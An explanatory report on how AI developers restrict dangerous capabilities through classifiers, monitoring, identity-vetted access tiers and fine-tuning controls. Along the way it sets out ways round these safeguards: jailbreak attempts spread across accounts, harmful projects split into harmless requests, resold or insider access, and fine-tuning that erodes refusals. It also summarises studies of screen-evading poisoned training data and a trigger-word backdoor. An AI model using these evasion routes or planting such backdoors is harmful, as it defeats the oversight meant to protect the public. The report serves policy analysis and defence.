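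Outside testing also became less consistent in the autumn. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release evaluations of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so. If the report is right, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 together without a pre-release check by the team that had made progress against Fable 5.

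### Making jailbreaks slow and costly

Anthropic no longer aims to stop every jailbreak. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it wanted to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone could use them at scale.

The lower ambition is reasonable. A user can phrase a request in practically unlimited ways, and the classifier has to let nearly all harmless phrasings through, so some harmful ones will probably get through too. Attackers can also study a defence and adapt to it. But the developer of a hosted service can record every failed attempt and act on it.

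The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that each flagged attempt carries a 2% chance that the developer closes the account, and that an attacker needs 200 flagged attempts to find a working jailbreak. The chance that the account survives that long is

$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8%. An attacker with a single account will almost certainly lose it first.

Attackers can defeat this protection if they can easily get more accounts. If 40 attackers each work on a separate account and share nothing, the chance that at least one account survives is about 51%. A single attacker who can continue on each new account from where the last one stopped does much better. That attacker needs only 200 attempts in total and will lose about four accounts ($200 \times 0.02$), and ten accounts would be enough more than 99% of the time. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to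 get another account. Identity checks can make this harder, but a market in resold accounts weakens them.

Account bans are also less effective when attempts go unflagged. If only one attempt in ten triggers a flag, 200 attempts produce 20 flags instead of 200, and the account's chance of staying open rises from 1.8% to about 67%. An attacker who practises on an open-weight model leaves no record of that practice with the developer.

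The developer could respond by closing accounts more readily. If each flag carried a 10% chance of closure, only about 12% of accounts would stay open after 20 flags. But a toxicologist whose honest work triggered the classifier 20 times would face the same odds, unless a reviewer could tell the toxicologist from the attacker.

The attacker also faces most of the difficulty before the jailbreak works. Afterwards, the attacker has a technique that the classifiers don't flag, and can use it or pass it on until the developer finds and fixes the weakness. Anthropic has set up a HackerOne programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks, and says it is creating a team to watch key reporting channels around the clock. To find jailbreaks that nobody reports, Anthropic has to look back through past conversations.

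### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

Some attackers may not need a jailbreak, because most of the tasks in a large harmful project also occur in legitimate ones. An attacker can ask for help with each task separately, without mentioning the purpose, and combine the answers offline. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time could miss the project even if it judges every exchange correctly.

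Developers' main answer is to monitor across requests. They check whether an account's requests over days or weeks add up to something worrying, rather than judging one exchange at a time. This can happen after the conversations are over, so the analysis can take longer and use more compute than a classifier that has to keep up with a live answer. The drawback is that the user already has the answers by then, though the developer can still close the account or alert the authorities.

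This kind of monitoring requires stored conversations, which is one reason Anthropic retains traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. The rule also covers later models of similar ability, and traffic that reaches the models through other companies' platforms. Anthropic says it will not use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose other than safety, that it logs all human access, and that it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

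The retention requirement mainly affects businesses. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that consumer subscriptions already had a retention period, so little changes for consumers. But a law firm or hospital that uses Fable 5 must now let Anthropic keep a copy of its prompts for a month, and those prompts may include clients' or patients' secrets. Promises about training and access logs reduce the risk of misuse inside Anthropic, but they do less to protect against theft of the data or a court order to hand it over.

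It's unclear how much keeping data for 30 days improves safety. That is long enough to catch a project completed in a week, but if a group spread 60 requests evenly over a year, any 30-day window would contain only about five, which may be too few to show a pattern. Forrester mentions that Anthropic has described cases in which it keeps data for longer, so the records of a suspicious account may not be lost. A group can also divide the work among several accounts or several companies' models, so that no single provider can see the whole project. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, but this falls short of providers comparing what the same customer has asked each of them.

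Monitoring across requests also produces false positives. Requests from a vaccine programme, taken together, can look more like a weapons programme than any one of them does alone.

### Rating a jailbreak

Soon after Fable 5's launch, people disagreed about whether anyone had jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have done so and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. But the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that users had got past the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days, and he called Fable 5 the "supposed safe version" of Mythos.

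The disagreement is partly about which jailbreaks count. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks requests inside the safety margin. It classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor, including the one that led to the US order that month. A wide safety margin makes minor jailbreaks more likely, because users have good reason to want the harmless requests in it unblocked. The number of jailbreaks alone is therefore a poor measure of danger.

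On 30 June, Anthropic proposed four criteria for rating a jailbreak, as a first step towards a standard that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
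| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works for | It works on narrow targets | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily someone can obtain the technique | It requires specialist knowledge | It is well known and available online |

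Anthropic published a fuller draft after Fable 5 returned to service in July. Under this draft, assessors add up the four scores to get a level on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy and well known it is. Assessors may raise the final level above the calculated one, for instance when no fix will be available soon, but may never lower it.

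Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have rated as severe, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that does the same today rates zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools seems right if the aim is to estimate how much harm it adds. But it also means that a jailbreak is rated less severe whenever a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though Fable 5 behaves no differently. Whoever assigns the score also has to know what all the other tools can do. A developer rating its own product has an interest in finding that other tools can do the same, so the scale would be more convincing if outsiders did the scoring. The scale also covers only cybersecurity.

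In its September system card, Anthropic reported that testers had found no critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. If "critical" refers to the same scale, this finding does not rule out a jailbreak one level down, at "high".

### What a breach is worth

Getting past the classifiers doesn't always give an attacker the model's full ability. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4's reasoning under two jailbreaks that disguise the exchange. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one technique and 32.3% with the other. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the second technique removed most of the ability an attacker would have wanted. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find techniques that weaken the model even less.

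Recent cybersecurity figures help show what a complete breach of Fable 5.2 would add. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's benchmark, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. A security firm found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by every other frontier model it tested. Other frontier models could therefore find most of what a jailbroken Fable 5.2 could, though they may have safeguards of their own. A breach would help attackers most with the remaining sixth, since defenders are less likely to have found those bugs already.

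How much an attacker gains from a jailbreak is much less certain in biology. The most direct evidence is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. If that still held, a novice who jailbroke a model would gain little, and the heavy blocking of biology requests would be hard to justify by the risk from novices.

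Anthropic has reached a more worrying conclusion about its newer models. In the Fable 5.1 system card, it judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic training to make a known weapon. The two findings are compatible. Fable 5.1 came out more than a year after the models in the trial. The findings also concern different people, since Anthropic's example of a basic technical background in 2025 was an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. And a trial of 153 people can miss a moderate effect, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the models gave no help. Still, the trial observed people doing laboratory work, while a developer's judgment about weapons has to rest on indirect tests because a direct test would be unethical. The trial is good reason to doubt that a model's strong performance on written questions carries over to laboratory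 work.

Experts may gain more than novices. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on research scenarios, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

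Mowshowitz, who reviews these system cards in detail, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of its higher threshold for biological risk. But he doubts that this kind of exercise would give advance warning of a model that overcame these failures of judgment. Without that warning, a developer could keep treating a breach as tolerable after it had become far more dangerous.

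## Identity checks and tiers of access

Banning an account stops an attacker only if another account is hard to get, and no classifier can distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who sends the same request. Developers therefore also try to find out who their customers are, and let vetted users access model capabilities they withhold from everyone else.

### Structured access and two kinds of customer check

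In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it worried about disinformation. It released successive versions in stages and shared the model with selected partners, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI. The staged release only delayed public access, since anyone could download the full weights by the end of 2019.

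Toby Shevlane described a more lasting arrangement in *Structured Access* (2022). Until then, AI researchers had mostly debated which information to publish, such as papers, code and weights. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, which people can use without having a copy. The developer then has to restrict what users can do with the model and stop them from removing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are much easier when the model runs in the cloud than on the user's own hardware.

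An arm's-length service lets the developer treat customers differently, but only if it uses a know-your-customer (KYC) check to find out who they are. The same term refers to a different proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). In it, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to verify their largest customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government could then notice when somebody was building a frontier model. It could also close a gap in export controls, since a company barred from buying advanced chips might still be able to rent them.

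Under Egan and Heim's scheme for monitoring training, a cloud company would learn that a customer had rented thousands of chips for three months, but not what people later asked the finished model. A model developer that checks its users learns who is using its model, but may know nothing about what they train elsewhere. A law requiring the cloud company's check would therefore regulate training, while one requiring the developer's check would regulate use. The distinction is less clear when someone rents chips to run an open-weight model, because then only the cloud company can check the user.

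### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which initially gave Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model, only to selected organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic wanted them to have time to fix vulnerabilities before similar models reached the public or attackers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) puts the original group at about 50, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. The 150 that joined in June included power, water and healthcare companies.

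A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Glasswing members Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It didn't have to train a second model, because it could change which classifiers applied to which customers.

A developer can lift the safeguards in one field and keep them in others. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. This follows the computer security principle of least privilege, which gives people only the access their work requires. It also limits the damage from a vetting mistake, since an impostor who passes as a penetration tester still can't get help with a biological virus.

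Since October, Anthropic has offered three levels of access for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, describes them as follows:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
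| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three levels include Mythos models, so an applicant who moves up gains permission to do more with the same model. Some uses remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and causing physical damage.

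Verified access has come more slowly in biology. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, its Life Sciences Verification Program had only just enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government. Other professional biologists still had to use the weaker Opus models for research. OpenAI runs a parallel programme that requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The last condition lets a reviewer check whether a request fits the institution's work, which the text of the request can't show. For example, a question about growing a bird flu virus makes sense from a poultry-vaccine institute but would make little sense from an advertising agency.

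OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, was originally called Trusted Access for Cyber. It has a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for work such as exploit development. Blue removes the usual cyber filters from OpenAI's general-purpose models. Red also gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work.

### How a firm gets in

When a small penetration-testing firm wants Red Team Access from Anthropic, an administrator of the firm's account applies on behalf of everyone. The administrator shows a physical passport, driving licence or similar document (photocopies don't count) and may have to take a live selfie. This makes it harder to invent applicants in bulk, but does not yet establish whether the applicant is a security professional.

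Next, the firm has to show that it is a real business in the right line of work. It gives its legal name, address and registration number. A well-known firm could then prove its standing with a single item, such as a recognised testing accreditation or credit for a recently published vulnerability. A small firm with no such proof needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
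- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted test report, statement of work or client reference from the past year

Anthropic asks for links it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An attacker could pass these checks with a front company, but would have to spend at least a year setting it up or buy an existing firm. This would seriously hinder an ordinary criminal but only slightly slow an intelligence service.

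The firm also describes how it will use the model. By default, approval covers only work on the firm's own systems, so a company that tests other people's systems needs a second approval for each service it sells. Its own staff must operate the model, and clients may receive only finished reports that the staff have reviewed.

For account security, the firm must also attest that it uses phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices and background checks, and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a password that lets a program use the model, and replacing it weekly means that a stolen key soon stops working. Anthropic's software can enforce some of these rules by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply. For others, such as background checks, Anthropic appears to rely largely on the firm's word.

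OpenAI is stricter about how individual members log in. They need a physical security key whose secret nobody can copy off the device, so a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify.

The firm accepts the programme's terms when it submits the application. If Anthropic approves the application, the administrator assigns access to named people. For Red Team Access, these people must belong to the team described in the application. If the firm exceeds its 75 places, all its workspaces lose their special access until the firm is back under the limit.

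From then on, Anthropic keeps the firm's data by default, and people review requests that its automated systems flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days.

An identity check can fail without any deception by the applicant. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed the affected people from Daybreak Blue and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. It hasn't said how many people it removed or whether any of them should never have been admitted.

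### How much the answers change

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how responses differ by level of access. A user asks for a program that exploits a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to check that a repair works. Standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to help detect vulnerable systems instead. For a vetted defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit but refuses to run it against a live server. Only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the attack.

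In August, OpenAI measured the difference with a test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test counts how often a model responds to requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining several exploits together, bypassing a login or gaining administrator rights. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports these results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
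|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue adds only half a percentage point because it removes the filters around the model, but Sol's own training still makes it refuse most requests of this kind. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less, partly because researchers had complained about the older Cyber model. The test mostly covers work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so the 2% figure shows little about whether Blue helps with malware analysis or repairing software.

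The test measures the model's willingness to comply, and an answer can count as completed without containing a working exploit. OpenAI wrote the test and doesn't give the number of requests or say whether any should be refused even to a vetted user. We therefore can't tell from the 95% figure how well GPT-5.6-Cyber would resist a criminal who got hold of a Red account.

Red users don't always get a more capable model. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits on one benchmark. On a harder one, which required a full exploit against the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, Sol with Blue access did best within the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol will apparently develop a browser exploit in a benchmark despite completing only 2% of requests for advanced offensive work, so its refusals probably depend a good deal on how the user frames the task.

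OpenAI also published one request that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered and the other three refused. The user wanted a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. A penetration tester could use such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could use it to take over the victim's accounts. At this level, protection against misuse comes almost entirely from vetting and monitoring the user.

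OpenAI has since made access depend on the model as well as the person. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the standard safeguards still apply to them on Astra, another OpenAI model. An organisation in the Red tier needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber and can reach it only from internet addresses that OpenAI has listed. Anthropic publishes no comparable completion rates for its tiers and warns approved users that its classifiers may still block some permitted work.

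### Ways around the vetting

An attacker who can't pass the checks can try to use someone else's verified account. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers combined software that directs AI agents through an attack with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers let people use a commercial model without their own account. Much of the attack software was built for legitimate security testing.

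The NCSC's findings show that unauthorized users get past basic account controls, but not that they have gained access through vetted accounts. The findings don't separate attacks that used resold access from those that used open models, or name the models that resellers offered. The agency also found that the tools exploited only familiar weaknesses and gave attackers no new abilities, which would be surprising if access to Mythos or Daybreak Red were widely for sale. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had described a similar trade in July, when underground markets were selling jailbroken models and AI hacking services.

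Physical security keys and short-lived API keys make it much harder to steal an account, but they do little to stop a member from selling access. The member can log in properly, paste in a stranger's requests and send back the answers. The developer would have to notice this from the requests themselves, for instance if those from a bank's security team were suddenly about attacking hospitals.

A corrupt insider is even harder to catch because their malicious work can pass for their job. Red Team Access is meant for developing exploits, and an exploit for a client's server looks much the same as one for a victim's. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this general promise doesn't give Anthropic a list of permitted targets. OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence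 about which systems a user is targeting and whether the work is authorised.

Insiders also pose a danger in fields other than AI. The US Justice Department concluded that an army biodefence scientist, Bruce Ivins, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. A scientist in such a post would probably pass any identity check a life sciences programme could devise.

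Many customers reach a model through Amazon, Google, Microsoft or a smaller platform, so the platform knows the customer rather than the model's developer. Anthropic therefore requires applicants to prove that they control the cloud account by having an administrator run a command or create a special role in it. On Google's Agent Platform, the customer must also agree to share data with Anthropic. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet let people at Anthropic review flagged requests, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with an exemption from data retention.

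Security companies can extend access further by building products on these models. *OpenAI Introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber Security Model*, a trade press article, names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the partners that may put OpenAI's cyber models into their products and services. The partners' customers don't automatically get direct access to the models. Anthropic also accepts such products, but so far only those in which customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Under both arrangements, the partner has to make sure its customers aren't using the product against somebody else.

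Anthropic has changed its position most on data retention. Its old application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose data Anthropic didn't keep. By September, Anthropic had relaxed the 30-day rule it introduced in June and was letting eligible businesses use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Those with an exemption can now also use the Cyber Verification Program for their internal work.

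Classifiers can still screen this traffic, but without stored records nobody can monitor it across requests. Anthropic plans to solve this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will keep the records on cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the customer will by default do any human review. This should work well against a rogue employee at an honest bank, since the bank also wants to catch that person, but it would be of little use if the customer were a front for attackers. OpenAI requires its own arrangement, Private Safety Processing, for GPT-6 Cyber projects that retain no data.

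### Who decides who is a defender

All these checks leave private companies to decide who gets the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company without access may be unable to match a competitor that has it. The developers also have a commercial interest in the arrangement, because they can sell a dangerous ability to selected customers while keeping it from the public.

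The RUSI commentary groups the objections under three headings:

- **Fragmentation.** Each developer sets its own tiers, and researchers don't always know what kind of access they have. The commentary asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what an applicant can do after a refusal.
- **Exclusion.** The losers are mostly outside the United States. When a US order in June barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended all its customers because it had no easy way to comply for foreigners alone. Countries that fear such a cut-off have more reason to build their own models or adopt Chinese open-weight ones.
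- **Capture.** With no common standard, each developer negotiates with the US government alone and has little leverage to refuse its demands. A developer may also want to please the government, because being a trusted partner helps it win contracts.

The obvious reply is to publish objective criteria and admit everyone who meets them. Both companies have moved in this direction since the commentary appeared. Anthropic now lists the evidence it wants from each type of applicant, and an independent researcher on an ordinary paid plan can apply for Defense Access. Even under the older system, legitimate users could get access quickly. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes applying after Claude blocked his work and getting approval a few days later.

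The reply is much weaker for the most powerful access. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that it could be forced to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are sensible, but an applicant can't check in advance whether it satisfies them, as it could if the requirement were a certificate. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government, and at first it offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A European grid operator could meet every technical requirement and still depend on a decision by the US government.

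Rejected applicants also have little recourse. Anthropic lets them submit better evidence after a week but describes no independent appeal. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Disclosing some of these details could help an attacker prepare a better application. An outside reviewer with access to the file could check a decision without revealing them to the applicant, but would make decisions slower and more expensive.

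Wide enrolment has a cost of its own, which a rough calculation can illustrate. Suppose that each year one approved user in 10,000 sells access, abuses it or loses it to a thief. With 200 organisations of 25 users each, 5,000 people have access, and the chance of at least one such case in a year is

$$1 - 0.9999^{5000} \approx 0.39$$

or about 39%. With 1,000 organisations of 75 users each, the chance is above 99.9%, and the expected number of cases is 7.5 a year. The rate is invented and real cases would vary greatly in seriousness, but the direction is clear. The more defenders a programme admits, the more it has to rely on catching misuse afterwards.

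This gives developers a reason to be generous with Defense Access and strict with Specialized Access, even if their motives are good. It also makes decisions about the strongest tools the most open to favouritism. The RUSI commentary recommends shared, published standards for access, and argues that they would help developers resist political pressure. A shared standard could reduce arbitrary refusals, but it would make any remaining wrongful refusals harder to get around. At present, a firm that Anthropic turns down can still apply to OpenAI.

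## Fine-tuning services and distillation

Classifiers and access tiers control what a model tells a customer, but a customer can also use a hosted model for training. Some providers sell fine-tuning, in which they train their own model further on examples the customer supplies. In distillation, the customer saves the model's answers and trains a different model on them. The provider still runs a fine-tuned model and can keep applying its classifiers to it, whereas the customer can run a distilled model anywhere.

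### How a fine-tuning service works

To use Google's fine-tuning service, a customer chooses a Gemini model and uploads a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The customer also sets a few options, such as how many times the training should go through the examples. Google's servers train the model and put it online for the customer, who can use it but doesn't get a copy of the weights.

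Such services often leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. In LoRA, a common kind of adapter, a large table of weights $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are much narrower tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the adapter holds about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The provider can therefore serve many customers' versions with the same large model.

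Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes another method Google offers, which uses no example answers. The customer supplies prompts and a rule for scoring answers, called a reward function. The model tries many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the customer's file contains no answers to read, a reviewer has to understand the reward function to work out what the job will teach the model.

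Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer's post-training made refusal the likely response, and that tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights only to match the customer's examples, so unless the provider adds examples of refusals, the tendency can weaken even if the customer means no harm. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which people with fine-tuning access removed a frontier model's safeguards.

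Fine-tuning a model on a customer's examples doesn't change the weights of a separate classifier, so the classifier can still screen the tuned model's answers. The low-compute probes in Anthropic's second-generation system are probably less reliable after fine-tuning, because it can shift the activations they use. A provider that relied on probes would have to retest them on each tuned model.

### Which models customers can tune

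None of the three big American developers offers public fine-tuning of its strongest model. Google comes closest, having made fine-tuning on examples generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google had made three newer Gemini 4 models available earlier that month, without mentioning fine-tuning for any of them.

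OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out a staged closure of the company's self-serve fine-tuning platform. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027 and use their tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* noted that customers could already fine-tune only GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 for shutdown in October. The notice gives no reason for the closure, so cost or weak demand may have mattered as much as safety.

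Anthropic has offered very little fine-tuning of its models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock, Amazon's platform for hosted models, the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024.

| Developer | Models that customers can tune | Terms |
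|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash (from examples); Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite (from rewards) | Available to cloud customers; using a tuned model costs 1.5 times as much as the base model |
| OpenAI | Larger GPT-4.1 variants | Active existing customers only; no new jobs from 6 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Through Amazon Bedrock, in one US region |

Keeping the strongest models out of fine-tuning services protects against misuse without requiring the provider to spot bad customers, but it also restricts legitimate ones. A hospital that wants a frontier model to write notes in its house style, for example, has to rely on instructions in the prompt. Customers who need fewer refusals can be given a more permissive model instead. Google offers vetted cyber defenders such a version of Gemini 4 through its Fairwind Program, so they have less reason to train the refusals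 away themselves.

### Checking a tuned model

A provider that offers fine-tuning can check jobs for misuse at several points. Before training, it can run a classifier over the uploaded examples and reject a job that contains dangerous material, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. This takes little compute and stops careless attackers. It also rejects some legitimate jobs, since a toxicology company may have good reasons to upload similar material.

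The provider can test the tuned model before the customer uses it. OpenAI's service has included a refusal test as part of the fine-tuning job. If a tuned model refuses all 300 forbidden requests in a test, the $3/n$ rule from the jailbreak tests puts its failure rate on similar requests below about 1%. But the customer may later send requests very different from those in the test.

The provider can also keep classifying answers for as long as the tuned model is in use. This is probably the most valuable check for weapons, because it doesn't depend on why the model answered. Even if fine-tuning has removed every refusal, the classifier can still catch an answer about nerve agents. But without the model's own refusals as a backup, any answer the classifier misses reaches the customer.

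Finally, the provider can restrict the service to verified customers. Fine-tuning customers are often businesses with a contract and a stated purpose, so a check should be less of a burden than it would be for chatbot users. OpenAI's cut-off dates aren't such a check, because they select customers by whether they used the service recently, regardless of what they use it for.

### Why screening each example is not enough

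A dataset can do harm even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong with any single example. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) had Claude write training data meant to pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaves badly in a general way, for instance by deceiving its users. Claude succeeded when it had enough attempts. The experiment was a deliberate stress test at Anthropic, so it shows what a persistent attacker with a capable model could do but doesn't measure how often customers' data has this effect.

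*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes a stranger problem, where the effect of an example depends on the other examples in the training data. In one experiment, the researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then mixed the same lists with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users. A model trained on the mixture answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't.

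This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Data poisoning normally gets weaker as clean data dilutes it, so the result is surprising. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. Suppose the model estimates how strongly to show a trait, here speaking German, by adding up what it has learned about the task and about the trigger:

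$$\hat{y} = w_{\text{task}}\,x_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}}\,x_{\text{trigger}}$$

Each $x$ is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it isn't. The number task and the name Michael always occur together in the 5,000 poisoned examples, so training on them determines only the sum of the two weights. According to the researchers, the model then puts most of the weight on the task, and Michael's name has little effect on an unrelated question. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so they push $w_{\text{task}}$ towards zero, and the trait has to come from the trigger's weight alone.

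This undermines two of a provider's checks. A reviewer could pull out the 5,000 suspicious lists, train a trial model on them and see nothing unusual. A tester could question the final model for days and miss the problem because they never typed "Michael".

The effect also occurred with a harmful trait, though less strongly. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the model received a particular instruction, but did not change it under an ordinary instruction. The experiments used small open models, mostly one with 8 billion parameters, and the size of the effect varied a lot between set-ups.

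Both studies concern misalignment and hidden backdoors, and neither tested whether fine-tuning can draw weapons knowledge out of a guarded model, so they bear only indirectly on gating. Davies and colleagues come closer to the misuse problem in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), where they argue that checking samples one at a time can't reliably stop fine-tuning attacks. A customer who unlocked weapons knowledge would still have to get the answers past the output classifier. But a model that had only become deceptive would not trigger a weapons classifier.

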